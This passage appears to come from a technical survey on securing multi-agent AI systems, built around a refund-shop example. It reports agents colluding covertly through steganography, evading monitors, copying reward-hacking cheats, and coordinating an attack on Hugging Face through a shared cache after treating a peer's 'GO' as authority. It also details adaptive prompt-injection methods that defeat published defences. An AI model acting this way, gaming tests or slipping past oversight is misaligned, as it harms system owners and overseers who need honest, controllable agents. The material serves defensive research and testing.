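The authority cut doesn't predict what models request. In another study, Nemotron requested the action in 40% to 50% of false-claim trials even when no signer was compromised and a valid proof was therefore impossible. Claude, by contrast, requested the action in only 0.8% of true-claim trials under the two-of-three rule. A shop with such an executor would be safe from fraud but would rarely give refunds, even to customers who were owed them.

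The study also tested valid proofs of false claims. When enough signers were compromised to reach the threshold, Llama always requested the action and the tool always committed it. With fewer compromised signers, neither ever happened. This illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers excluded Claude and Nemotron after both failed behavioural checks in the pilot.

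### Rewritten messages and signs of identity

Changing the route by which messages reach the executor may not greatly reduce its requests for bad actions. Zhu and colleagues first varied the route while keeping the final message the same. None of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which they defined as at least 10 points.

When the components along the route could rewrite the message, the effects were larger but inconsistent. In one comparison, changing the route lowered the rate of committed actions on false claims by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude, raised it by 6.7 for Llama and left Nemotron's unchanged. The routes differed in several ways at once, so the cause is unclear. No large effect appeared in three or more models, and a builder could not safely recommend any one route for all of them.

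Information about the sender's identity had mixed effects too. The table shows how often each model requested the action when the claim was false. The study had no payment tool.

| Model | Unsigned claim | Verified identity | Out-of-date or out-of-scope identity | Metadata that gives no authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
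| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.3% | 98.3% | 46.7% | 95.0% |

Verifying the sender's identity stopped Nemotron from acting on both false and true claims. Metadata that should have made no difference made it act much more often on both. In an earlier study that combined a verified identity with delegated authority, Claude and Nemotron became 33 to 42 points more likely to act on false claims, with a similar increase for true ones. These signals changed how willing the models were to act but didn't help them tell true claims from false ones.

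All the tasks were synthetic, and several models dropped out of individual studies. An attempt to test all three boundaries together failed because components along the route produced malformed messages. The study therefore supports measuring requests and commits separately, but it can't show how often either goes wrong in deployed systems.

### When the attacker has the key

A signature shows which key approved an action, but the attacker may hold that key. Safin and colleagues tested this in their pipeline, where a validator reviews tasks before an executor changes a database of emails. The executor required a signed token that could be used only once, for one task. It also checked each action against a separate policy stating which actions were allowed on which data.

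In the main attack, a compromised routine replaced the validator and forged approvals. Every unsafe task reached execution without the token and policy checks, but none did with both in place, even though the validator was still compromised. The researchers then tried each check alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy still blocked every unsafe task, but the token blocked none because the attacker could sign valid tokens. Tokens should still help against attackers without the key, but the researchers didn't test that.

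The researchers derived the first version of the policy from the same labels they used to score the results, so it could hardly fail. A second version, written by hand without the labels, also let no unsafe action through. But the same team wrote the policy and the 60 tasks, and the policy agreed with the labels on every task. The result shows that code can contain a compromised reviewer when the rules are right, but it doesn't show that a builder will get them right.

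Enforcement also made it safer to relax the validator. In a second attack, a retrieved document contained a fake approval, which caused the validator to block 49% of legitimate tasks. Adding a model that removed such claims lowered this to 7%. The validator then approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, up from none, but the policy blocked them.

### Rules outside the agent

Companies can already buy this kind of enforcement. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks every tool call passing through a gateway, outside the agent's code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway blocks every call by default, and the company using it writes rules to permit particular calls. In one example, a rule permits refunds below $500, and another forbids refunds more than 90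 days after the order. A prohibition always overrides a permission. Software also checks the rules for mistakes before they take effect, such as a rule that never permits anything because it applies only to customers who are both gold and platinum members.

Other systems also consider what led to the call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules that individual agents can't override. SEAgent labels each tool, agent and database in advance, for example by how sensitive it is and whether its content is trustworthy. It then records how information travels between them and blocks calls at the end of a forbidden path.

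In their example, a user installs a search agent with a hidden instruction to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy and has permission to open the door, so a check on that agent alone would allow the call. SEAgent blocks it because the call path begins with an unverified agent. This is another confused deputy attack, and the evidence that SEAgent stops this kind is a single case study. Ji and colleagues tested injected instructions more widely. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent.

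Like the labels in FIDES, such path rules can block too much. If the shop's chat model had opened a customer's tracking link, one of these rules would block the refund even if the customer was honest. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule covers, so forgetting a rule can let a harmful call through, whereas in AWS's service the same mistake would block legitimate work.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) checks the details of each tool call. If the user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, the system creates a permission for one payment of that amount to that recipient. An injected instruction can still persuade the agent to request a payment to someone else, but the request doesn't match the permission. In one test, removing the checks on these details raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

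| System | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent, on AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% | Blocked no harmless tasks that used one or two tools and 5.1% of those that used more; about 3–6 ms for policy checks |
| ToolFence, on AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 2 points fewer ordinary tasks completed; 1.63 times the running time |

The figure for tasks SEAgent blocked comes from a different benchmark, where its accuracy was about 4 points higher than the unprotected agent's with one tool, 8 points lower with two and 4 points higher with three or more. The delay was measured in a third test that didn't enforce the policies. ToolFence was much faster than CaMeL, which took 12.95 times as long as the unprotected agent.

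A model still writes ToolFence's permissions, by translating the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. A second model can add a permission if the agent needs a step that the first didn't foresee. Without the second model, the system completed 35.8% of tasks under attack instead of 44.3%. But attackers can also try to persuade this model. In long tasks, they spread false information over several records until a harmful action looked like a necessary step, and up to 38.3% of those attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues note that the second model could be led to grant overly broad permissions. The code applies each permission exactly, so it would not block a harmful action that a wrongly granted permission allows.

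The two defences that Xu and colleagues tested also relied on a model's translation. Checking calls against the original request used 6.6% to 19.3% more tokens, while passing the rules down the chain used 16.2% to 42.0% more and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points. The shop can avoid this translation for refunds, because they are routine enough for a programmer to write the rules once.

### Approvals that no longer apply

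Suppose an employee approves a refund on Monday because a parcel is missing. The parcel arrives on Tuesday, and the executor requests the refund on Wednesday. The signature is genuine and the approval may still be within its time limit, but the reason for it no longer holds. Programmers call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents that read something in one step and act on it in a later one.

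Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 published security flaws of a related kind in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12, the approval never covered the action the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

The proposed remedy is to check the approval and the facts behind it in the same operation that makes the change. The check must also confirm that the approval applies to those facts. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a record, and the record then moves to version 8. Someone approves the change again for version 8 but then withdraws that approval. If the tool checks separately whether an approval is live and whether an approved version is current, the version 7 approval could pass the first check and the version 8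 approval the second, although nobody currently approves the change to version 8.

This checking added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds compared with a simpler authorisation check. It was needed because all five models, when not told that an approval had lapsed, mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised changes, even when they could have looked up the new status. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these changes by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

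Permissions can also run out with use. If an approval covers one refund, the executor can't use it to pay the same customer twice. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, show that editing such limits can easily break them. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the system uses the first permission on the list that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can then delete A again but not B. Widening a permission can therefore block legitimate work and allow actions the owner never intended, so a builder should test whole sequences of actions after changing a rule.

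### Looking up the facts

A proof can match the refund, be recent and carry enough signatures, and still support a false claim. Zhu and colleagues stress that their tool can't detect this, because it checks who approved the claim and has no independent information about whether the claim is true.

The same problem affects rules without signatures. In AWS's example of a 90-day limit on refunds, the order date is an input to the tool call, and AWS explains that the model supplies such inputs. If the model gives a false date, the rule will permit a refund on an old order. The customer's membership level is safer because it comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter. The order date would be safer too if the tool read it from the shop's database.

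ToolFence has a similar limit. In one of its tests, all five wrongly permitted actions came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The payment matched the request, so the check allowed it.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes that agents attach evidence to their claims. A separate service records events in a log that the agents can't write to, and the receiver counts a claim as proven only if those records support it, so an agent's own report that the tests passed is never enough. The receiver also has to check what an approval was for, since an agent could name a harmless file-reading step "refund-81-approved" and get a person to approve it.

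In Ghosh's benchmark, the system rejected 626 of 712 false messages, accepted 76 with a warning that a claim was unproven, and accepted 10 without one. All 712 were accepted when sent as ordinary messages in Google's Agent2Agent format. The 76 accepted with a warning are harmless only if the receiver heeds it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) finds that models approve risky actions much more often when a handoff omits that a claim was unverified, and recommends storing that status as structured data attached to the claim. For a payment, it seems simplest to have the tool refuse anything unproven.

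All ten lies that got through cited a real event that later events had undone, such as a test that passed before someone changed the code. The sender chooses which records to attach, so it can leave out the later failure. A receiver avoids this problem by looking up the current state itself.

The shop's payment tool could do this for most refunds by reading the order, payment and delivery records itself at the time of payment. The chat model could then influence whether the executor requests a refund, but not the facts the tool uses to decide. Shivakumar and colleagues take email recipients from a designated directory for the same reason. Both designs still require trust in whoever keeps the records. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised directory could supply the wrong address even if their system followed its rules correctly.

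Records can also be wrong without an attack. A delivery record shows that a driver marked the parcel as delivered, not that the customer has it. A tool that always relies on this record will refuse some honest customers, but one that accepts the chat model's explanation instead can again approve false claims. The shop could ask the carrier for a delivery photo or location, which the chat model can't write. If the carrier has neither, the shop could pay small claims up to a fixed limit per customer and send larger ones to an employee.

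## Collusion, imitation and influence in groups of agents

Requiring two models to approve a refund helps a shop only if each model judges the claim independently. Models that exchange messages or read the same records may not judge independently. They can coordinate against the system's owner, copy one another's misconduct, or drift towards the view of a member that never changes its own. These problems can arise without one model arguing another into a decision, so a builder who has tested every pair of models for persuasion could still miss them.

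### Hidden messages in ordinary text

Collusion means that components work together against the interest of the system's owner or user. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) studies a form that someone reading the agents' messages wouldn't notice, because the agents use steganography to hide messages in text that looks ordinary. In a simple case, the first letters of an agent's sentences could spell out a word.

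The sender and receiver of a hidden message have to share a way of encoding and decoding it. The strongest schemes also need a secret, shared list of random numbers, and no statistical test can then tell their output from ordinary text. Agents that never agreed on a code might still settle on the same obvious one, as two people who lose each other at a station might both go to the main entrance.

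Motwani and colleagues argue that agents could come to collude secretly without any intention to deceive. Suppose the agents score 10 points on their task if they collude and 6 if they don't, but lose 8 points if someone catches them colluding. Open collusion would then score 2 points and hidden collusion 10. Training that rewards higher scores would therefore favour hidden collusion if the agents were capable of it.

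In 2024, models had limited ability to collude secretly, though GPT-4 was significantly better at it than earlier models. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that agents could identify partners willing to collude through clues in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without being told to signal, and that monitors that could read the whole conversation often missed it.

### Collusion without instructions

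An agent that can collude won't necessarily do so without being asked. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19 models. Teams of agents divided up work, such as software tickets, to earn the highest joint score. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described it neutrally and left the instructions unchanged. A language model rated the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The researchers also measured whether the pair's choices gave them an advantage over the other agents.

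The private channel raised the conversation score by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It had no detectable effect on the pair's advantage, which rose by 0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19). Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe the unprompted collusion as mostly talk. GPT-4.1 mini did gain an advantage in a longer follow-up, but the researchers had picked that model because its first result was high.

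Even the agents' messages may be fairly innocent. In the paper's example of an unprompted message, one agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the other choose something else, to avoid duplicating work. Two agents with an extra channel will coordinate more, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate.

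Models behaved worse when they were competing. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two games either a private channel to one partner or secret strategic hints. They told the agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and the agents could refuse it. Ten of 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

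The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused when the offer called the tool unfair. When it didn't, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted neutrally worded offers, at varying rates. Accepting a private channel that nobody has called unfair is weak evidence of bad intent. But if a model refuses in a test that calls the tool unfair, a builder can't infer that it will refuse in a deployed system, where nobody gives that warning.

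Zeng and Rudzicz tested four small models in a bluffing game. Partners who had a private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

The two studies differ in many ways, but incentives may explain part of the contrast. Nakamura and colleagues' agents shared one goal, while Zeng and Rudzicz's could gain from others' losses. A shop that scores both its chat model and its executor on closed complaints rewards both for paying doubtful refunds. Scoring the executor on correct refunds instead would remove its reward for paying doubtful ones.

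### The shared cache at OpenAI

In a serious case this year, agents coordinated without anyone giving them a channel. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran training and cybersecurity tests in which most agents worked alone in separate sandboxes, but the agents could install software through a shared package cache. In May, an agent in training left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and agents went on to use the cache as a message board. Security staff rebuilt the cache in early July after an outage, and the rebuild incidentally erased the messages. By 8 July, agents stuck on their test tasks had created a new board.

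OpenAI also invited investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

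The agents divided the work among themselves, and some began pursuing the group's goals in place of their own tasks. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because this was outside its task. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the work, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents also had more influence than others. METR estimates that a single agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

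Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The incident is much stronger evidence than the games are that agents will coordinate against their owner's wishes, because nobody designed it to test collusion. But the conditions were unusual. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that attempts to compromise infrastructure on the same tests could be more than 100 times rarer with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. The company believes the habit of communicating came from training in which other agents were supposed to work as teams.

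Impossible tasks are common outside laboratories. If a shop tells its chat model to resolve every complaint, the model will get some that it can't resolve honestly. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising impossible tasks and stopping. The shop can similarly count passing a complaint to an employee as a proper outcome.

### Copying a cheat that the system accepted

Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack after reading what others were already doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured the effect of such examples on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (counting an agent again in each round).

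Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the tests and allowed the agent to stop and report the problem. Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. Agents in teams could also read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Ordinary software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, including the faulty one, so it rejected honest code and accepted code that cheated successfully.

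The table shows how often agents cheated. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
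| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer is the most relevant case for a builder who relies on a gatekeeper. It approved only one of 172 cheats, which is almost perfect by the usual measure. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it cheated too.

Vaid considers whether the "accepted" label may act as permission or the record may simply supply code that works. There is evidence for both explanations. Agents working alone with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 for agents with an empty record and no such statement. The statement gave permission of a sort but no method. But most agents copied a cheat that the record labelled rejected, which is hard to explain by permission alone.

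Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

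How often agents copy a cheat also depends on the model. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most of the experiments, including those on networks, used only GPT-5.6 Luna.

In the shop, a log of past refunds could have a similar effect. If the executor reads that the system paid a doubtful claim last week, it may treat the payment as a precedent. The log given to the executor should therefore leave out other customers' cases, or include only those an employee has checked.

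### Examples and arguments

Seeing others break a rule can affect an agent more than hearing reasons to break it. In *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (2026), Viljami Laurmaa of the security company Check Point asked an agent to write a report that required a file from a prohibited folder. Before each step, the agent read a board with scripted updates from ten teammates. The agent opened the folder in 33% of runs without any pressure. When teammates argued for opening it, the rate fell to between 9% and 17%.

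Laurmaa then had teammates promise to obey the rule and later report that they had opened the folder, without giving reasons or asking the agent to do the same. The rate was 44% when no teammate reported opening the folder and 98% when eight did.

The fall under direct argument seems to contradict Smith and colleagues, whose persuaders won more approvals. But those persuaders could adapt to the gatekeeper's replies, while Laurmaa's teammates followed a script. The teammates also argued against an explicit prohibition, which may have drawn the agent's attention to it. Laurmaa's study covers only one unnamed model in one scenario, but it gives builders reason to test the effect of examples as well as arguments.

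A builder reading the agent's logs would not have found the influence, because in more than 400 violations the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason. Vaid's agents often did cite the acceptance of earlier cheats, so written reasoning sometimes helps builders detect influence, but they can't rely on it.

### A member that never changes its view

A group can also go wrong because one member keeps repeating the same opinion. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to study how people's opinions change in groups. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its original opinion, its current opinion and the opinions of the agents it hears from:

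*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = γᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *b*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s opinion in round *t*, and *s*ᵢ is its prior, the opinion it had before the discussion. The prior weight γᵢ is the share of the new opinion that always comes from the prior. The rest is split between the agent's current opinion, with weight αᵢ, and the opinions of others, with weight 1 − αᵢ. Finally, *w*ᵢⱼ is how much of its attention to others agent *i* gives to agent *j*. (The paper's list of symbols describes *w*ᵢⱼ the other way round, but the equation requires this reading.)

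Suppose the opinion is the probability that a parcel is lost. The chat model always says 1. The executor has read the delivery record and starts at 0. It hears only from the chat model and gives the chat model's opinion and its own current one equal weight, so α = 0.5 and *w* = 1. Its prior contributes γ × 0 = 0, which leaves

*b*(*t* + 1) = (1 − γ)(0.5*b*(*t*) + 0.5).

If the prior weight is 0.2, the equation becomes 0.4*b*(*t*) + 0.4. The executor's opinion rises to 0.40, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.65 over the first four rounds and settles at about 0.67, where *b* = 0.4*b* + 0.4. If the prior weight is 0.6, the equation is 0.2*b*(*t*) + 0.2 and the opinion settles at 0.25. With no weight on the prior, the opinion would eventually reach 1.

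An executor that pays whenever it thinks a loss is more likely than not would pay in the first case and refuse in the second, although the chat model offers no new evidence in either. The number of rounds also matters. Even with the low prior weight, the executor's estimate is only 0.40 after one message and passes one half after the second, so limiting how often the chat model can repeat a claim would help.

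Abedini and colleagues checked the model against groups of language models discussing multiple-choice questions. The agents reported a probability for each answer over ten rounds. The fitted equations explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the type of question. When the researchers fitted the equations only to the earlier rounds, the equations explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. This test is easier than it sounds, because opinions usually settle within ten rounds and are easy to predict once they have settled.

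The equations also predict that a stubborn agent's influence depends on its position in the group. Abedini and colleagues tested groups of six in which one agent, the attacker, defended a wrong answer. Either every agent communicated with every other, or all messages passed through one hub agent. The table gives the attacker's share of the group's average final opinion, calculated from their formulas for the two prior weights in the example, assuming equal attention to each teammate. The last column gives the measured rate at which honest agents abandoned a correct answer, averaged over six language models.

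| Attacker's position | Predicted share, prior weight 0.2 | Predicted share, prior weight 0.6 | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the hub | 72% | 38% | 65% |
| In a group where everyone communicates | 40% | 22% | 33% |
| At the edge, connected only to the hub | 29% | 18% | 24% |

The predicted and measured columns describe different quantities, so only the order of their values can be compared, and that order is the same in both. The predicted shares also include the attacker's own opinion, which makes up a sixth of the average.

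An orchestrator usually sits at the hub, so it is the worst component for an attacker to control. Adding honest agents does little to limit a hub attacker, whose predicted share falls only to 67% or 25% as the group grows, depending on which of the two prior weights is used. For an attacker in either of the other positions, the predicted share falls to zero as the group grows if agents divide their attention equally.

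Making agents rely more on their priors protects them from a stubborn agent but also makes them ignore one that is right. Abedini and colleagues instead suggest that the system's owner regularly test the agents on questions with known answers and reduce the influence of those that do badly. They report that this works even against attackers that adapt to it. For a refund, the owner can remove the chat model's influence entirely by having the payment tool read the delivery record itself.

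### Different models, fresh contexts and fewer shared stores

People often suggest using models from different developers to keep checkers independent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works, that agents with the same model, instructions or sources can agree without providing independent evidence. If two checkers each wrongly approve 10% of bad refunds and their errors are independent, both approve only 1%. If one checker instead approves half of the bad refunds that the other approves, both approve 5%.

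Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment gives some evidence that mixing models can obstruct collusion. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but it nearly always invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be its partner, and Claude refused. Only 3% of the offers led to a working alliance. The protection came from Claude's response to one particular wording, and Claude might have accepted if the wording had been neutral.

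Vaid's results similarly suggest that a team should include at least one model that reports cheating, but choosing that model is difficult. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Laustsen and colleagues' results were also mixed, so a builder has to test any new checker on the actual task. As with the refund signers, separate evidence is likely to help more than a different model.

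Fresh contexts are a cheaper remedy, and the evidence for them is better. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. The shop can start the executor afresh for every refund at almost no cost.

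A fresh context doesn't help if the new agent can find the old messages somewhere else. OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the board and joined in.

Having another model paraphrase each message before delivery should destroy hidden codes that depend on exact wording. Motwani and colleagues consider this insufficient because agents can also hide information in their choice of what to say, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. Paraphrasing also often worsens performance on the task. It should do nothing against imitation or a stubborn agent, since those depend on the plain meaning of the messages. Limiting messages to a form with a few fixed fields is more restrictive, but two agents could still use a particular reason code as a signal.

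Removing shared stores deals with more of these problems. Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a channel, even if it is meant to hold software packages. Builders should look for caches, logs and temporary folders as well as the channels they designed. Giving each agent its own copy, or letting agents read a store but not write to it, closes the channel. OpenAI's response to the incident included more strongly isolated sandboxes.

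Many systems need some shared record, because agents are more useful when they can build on one another's work. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against the system's own records each reduced collusion. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Deleting rejected attempts to cheat from the record might also help, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

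Cutting every connection between agents would also stop honest agents from warning one another. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater with no label on its work led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But a note placed in the record made almost no difference, and a warning helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat. An honest agent should be able to report a problem directly to the system's owner or to code that can halt the work, so that stopping the cheat doesn't depend on other agents heeding the warning.

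## Testing a separated system

The success rates in the research come from other people's models, tasks and channels. They vary too much for the shop to predict whether its own chat model could persuade its executor to issue a bad refund, so the shop has to test the system it plans to run. A weak separation can still pass if the test uses too few attacks or outdated ones.

### The procedure

1. Write down the forbidden outcome in terms that code can check. "Nobody manipulates the executor" is too vague, but a program can search the payment log for refunds that the delivery record contradicts.
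2. Run an honest sender as a baseline. It passes on the request plainly and, if the executor refuses, submits the same request again without arguing.
3. Run three hostile senders on the same cases. One has read injected text, one argues using only true statements, and one lies.
4. Give every sender the same number of turns, and give the executor the same number of chances to approve.
5. Record what the executor requests separately from what the payment tool commits.
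6. Repeat the test whenever either model changes, and after any change to the instructions, the tools or the channel.

The honest sender has to resubmit because repetition alone may win some approvals, an effect that Smith and colleagues did not measure separately.

Testing with separate hostile senders shows the builder what to fix. If only the lying sender gets refunds, a better injection filter won't help, and the shop needs records that the chat model can't write. Requests show how much the system depends on the payment tool to stop a gullible executor. If a task has several stages, it also helps to record at which stage each attack failed.

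The test should also include customers who deserve refunds, since an executor that refused everyone would otherwise pass. It should be repeated with a single model that both talks to customers and can use the payment tool. If the single model does just as well, the separation isn't protecting anything. Researchers often leave this comparison out. Yang and colleagues examined 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems. Twenty-one studied attacks that have a single-agent counterpart, but only six of those tested the single agent.

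Finally, testers need to check that the hostile senders really attacked. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used models to write injections, and some of the models refused. A few produced an injection that warned the target not to trust it. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of searches ended in an empty text or a refusal, and new instructions halved that figure. A similar problem arose in *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against injection. The adaptive attack in that study never got a useful signal to improve on, so the researchers rightly did not count its failure as evidence that the defence works.

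### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

The easiest test is to run a published collection of attacks. But developers can train models and filters on the same collection, and a real attacker can change the text after each failure.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers that adapt. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four kinds of attack, each of which repeatedly tried a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The first used the target model's internal calculations to choose better words. The second trained an attacking model by rewarding it for successes. In the third, a model rewrote the most promising texts over many generations. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, the researchers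 chose the attack they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

| Approach | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Over 90%, except PIGuard (71%) |
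| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited content out of a model. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

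The percentages aren't comparable, because the researchers tested each defence on its own benchmark. The search also received the detectors' confidence scores, which real attackers often can't see. None of the 12 defences limits in advance what a tool can do, so the results aren't evidence against CaMeL or a payment tool that checks the records itself. They do show that a low score on fixed attacks is almost worthless as evidence about a defence that relies on a model's judgement.

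Later work has also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack on each of several defences for a small Qwen model. On average, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

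*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant follow-up for current models. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 16 copies of an attacking model share notes while searching for an injection that worked, with up to 320 tries per scenario. The injections tried to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, so the target model couldn't resist just by recognising a dangerous request. The attackers succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of seven models, and in at least 90 against each of the others. The researchers had switched off Gemini's external defences, so these figures apply to the models and not to Google's products.

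The result depended heavily on which model was attacking. Within 150 tries, three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, but copies of Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios. Testing with only the weaker models would have made Argon look fully resistant. Attackers also did much better when they could reuse what had worked in earlier scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, this raised Argon's success rate within 150 tries from 65% to 95%.

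Short tests can also mislead. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid secrets in a model's instructions and had an adaptive attacker try to extract them. None of the five common defences they tested had failed completely after 250 attacks, but all five did after between 390 and 2,770. The defences failed suddenly after long periods in which the attacker made almost no progress, so a long run of failed attacks is weak evidence that the next thousand will fail.

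In the same study, code that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But the scoring counted a secret as leaked only if its exact text appeared, which is what the filter blocked. A secret spelled backwards would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. (Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.) The shop should therefore have someone who didn't write the payment tool's rule decide in advance which refunds are wrong, and score the tool against those decisions rather than against its own rule.

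### What zero successes can show

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts on each Claude model in auto mode give an upper bound of about 0.4% per model, if the attempts were independent.

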